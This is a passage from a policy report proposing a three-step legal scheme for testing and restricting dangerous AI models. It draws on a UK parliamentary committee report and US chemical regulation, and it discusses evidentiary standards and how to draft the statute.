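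*Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Developers do not have to provide evidence of safety before release, and the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model. The AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' cooperation but is not a regulator. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the public and company assessments of a model differ, as they do in the invented case.

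The committee also wants the government to define the harms and the level of risk that society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. Setting these limits first is sensible because a power to stop a model is hard to use fairly, and hard to challenge, until someone has defined the level of danger that justifies using it.

### Three decisions, three standards

These positions are easier to reconcile if a law treats testing, temporary restriction and lasting restriction as separate decisions. Suppose a wrongful permanent restriction and a missed danger would each cost $500 million. Permanent restriction then makes sense when the probability of danger is above 50 percent. A test that costs $2 million and is certain to reveal the danger is worth ordering once that probability exceeds 0.4 percent, because 0.4 percent of $500 million is $2 million. If the test detects only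 half of real dangers, the threshold rises to 0.8 percent.

The threshold for a temporary restriction falls between the other two. If a wrongful 60-day restriction would cost $50 million, and the danger could cause its $500 million of damage within those 60 days, the threshold is about 9 percent. These percentages don't belong in a statute, because the costs are invented, but the order of the three thresholds would stay the same even if the numbers changed a lot.

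| Decision | What the agency would have to show | How long it could last | How the developer could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order tests and access to records | Specific facts giving reason to suspect that the model meets the capability threshold | A fixed testing period, with release if the agency is late | Ask the agency to narrow the order, then a court if it refuses |
| Restrict temporarily | Reasonable grounds to believe that the model meets the threshold and could cause serious harm before a full decision | 60 days, renewable once and only with new evidence | See the grounds at once and get a court hearing within two weeks |
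| Restrict lastingly | On the whole record, that the model more likely than not meets the threshold | One year, unless a new test supports renewal | Comment on a draft, then seek ordinary court review |

No one seems to have proposed this full scheme for AI. This report assembles it from existing laws and partial proposals, and the time limits are only illustrative. The temporary step resembles an emergency species listing. The EU's AI Act has several of the pieces, including interim measures and alerts based on "reason to suspect", but it doesn't arrange them as three steps with rising standards. Anthropic's proposal comes closest among the American ones, because its provisional remedies for imminent catastrophic risks would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld them. De Mooy's proposal includes a fixed delay for gathering evidence.

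American chemical law already works roughly this way. The EPA can require tests if a chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk and the existing information is insufficient. In 1988 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the EPA needs only a more than theoretical basis for suspecting such a risk, and doesn't have to show that the risk is more likely than not. The EPA can ask a court for emergency relief if a hazard is imminent. To place a lasting restriction on a chemical already in use, it must find that the chemical does present an unreasonable risk.

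In the invented case, the agency could easily order more tests. It could probably also restrict the model for 60 days, because the three break-ins are specific facts. It would have to explain why an attack might come that soon. It could not impose a lasting restriction while its staff were evenly split. During the 60 days, it would have to test the model against defended networks and find out whether attackers could get similar hacking tools. If the results were still balanced, it would have to lift the restriction.

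The June letter to Anthropic would have been harder to justify. A demonstrated bypass might have been enough for a testing order within hours. But a temporary restriction would have required written grounds, and within two weeks a judge would have heard the claim that rival models had the same weakness.

Both sides have good objections to the scheme. Sixty days is a large part of a model's commercial life, so developers may take little comfort in a restriction being temporary. The threat of a restriction could also push companies into concessions that no court ever reviews. Cato already describes the current tests as voluntary in name only. Barring the agency from renewing a restriction on the same evidence would help, as would a public log of every restriction, including any it threatened and then dropped.

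People worried about catastrophe may find 60 days too short, because the agency could not finish a laboratory trial with beginners in that time and would have to rely on quicker tests. Those tests would be enough if the law set a capability threshold they can measure, but probably not if it required proof that the model would help real attackers. The legislature would have to accept that some models that exceed such a threshold will turn out to be harmless.

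### Drafting the clause

A statute that says only "best available science" would leave most of these questions to the courts. The Toxic Substances Control Act is a better template than the Endangered Species Act because, since 2016, it has listed five things the EPA must consider when applying that phrase. These considerations apply quite well to AI.

| What the chemical law tells the EPA to consider | A possible equivalent for AI models |
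|---|---|
| Whether the methods are reasonable for the intended use of the information | Whether the test measures the ability named in the capability threshold |
| Whether the information is relevant to the decision | Whether it concerns this version of the model, or one similar enough |
| How clearly and completely the data, assumptions and methods are documented | Whether the file records the tools, safeguards, number of attempts and failed runs |
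| How well the variability and uncertainty are described | Whether the evaluator reports margins of error and the chance that the test missed an ability |
| How far others have independently verified or reviewed the work | Whether a second team repeated the test or cleared experts examined the logs |

The word "available" also needs a definition. In the goshawk case, it meant that the wildlife service had no duty to do its own studies. An EPA regulation on chemicals defines "reasonably available" information to include what the agency can reasonably generate or obtain before its deadline. An AI statute should copy that part of the definition and add a power to demand access to the model.

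The five considerations concern the quality of evidence, so the clause would have to set the standard of proof separately. For a lasting restriction it might read: "The agency must find by a preponderance of the evidence that the model, when used with tools reasonably available to attackers, meets the capability threshold." That wording would settle the argument over hacking tools in the invented case, or at least reduce it to the factual question of which tools attackers can get. The statute would also have to state which side bears the burden at each step, whether a rival model already on sale counts in the developer's favor, and what happens when a deadline passes.

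More detail gives developers more grounds to sue, because a company could argue that the agency had neglected each of the five considerations. The chemical law reduces this risk by requiring the EPA to consider them "as applicable", so a weakness on one point does not automatically defeat a finding. An AI law should keep those words, because the first team to discover a dangerous ability may not have had time to find a second team to confirm it.
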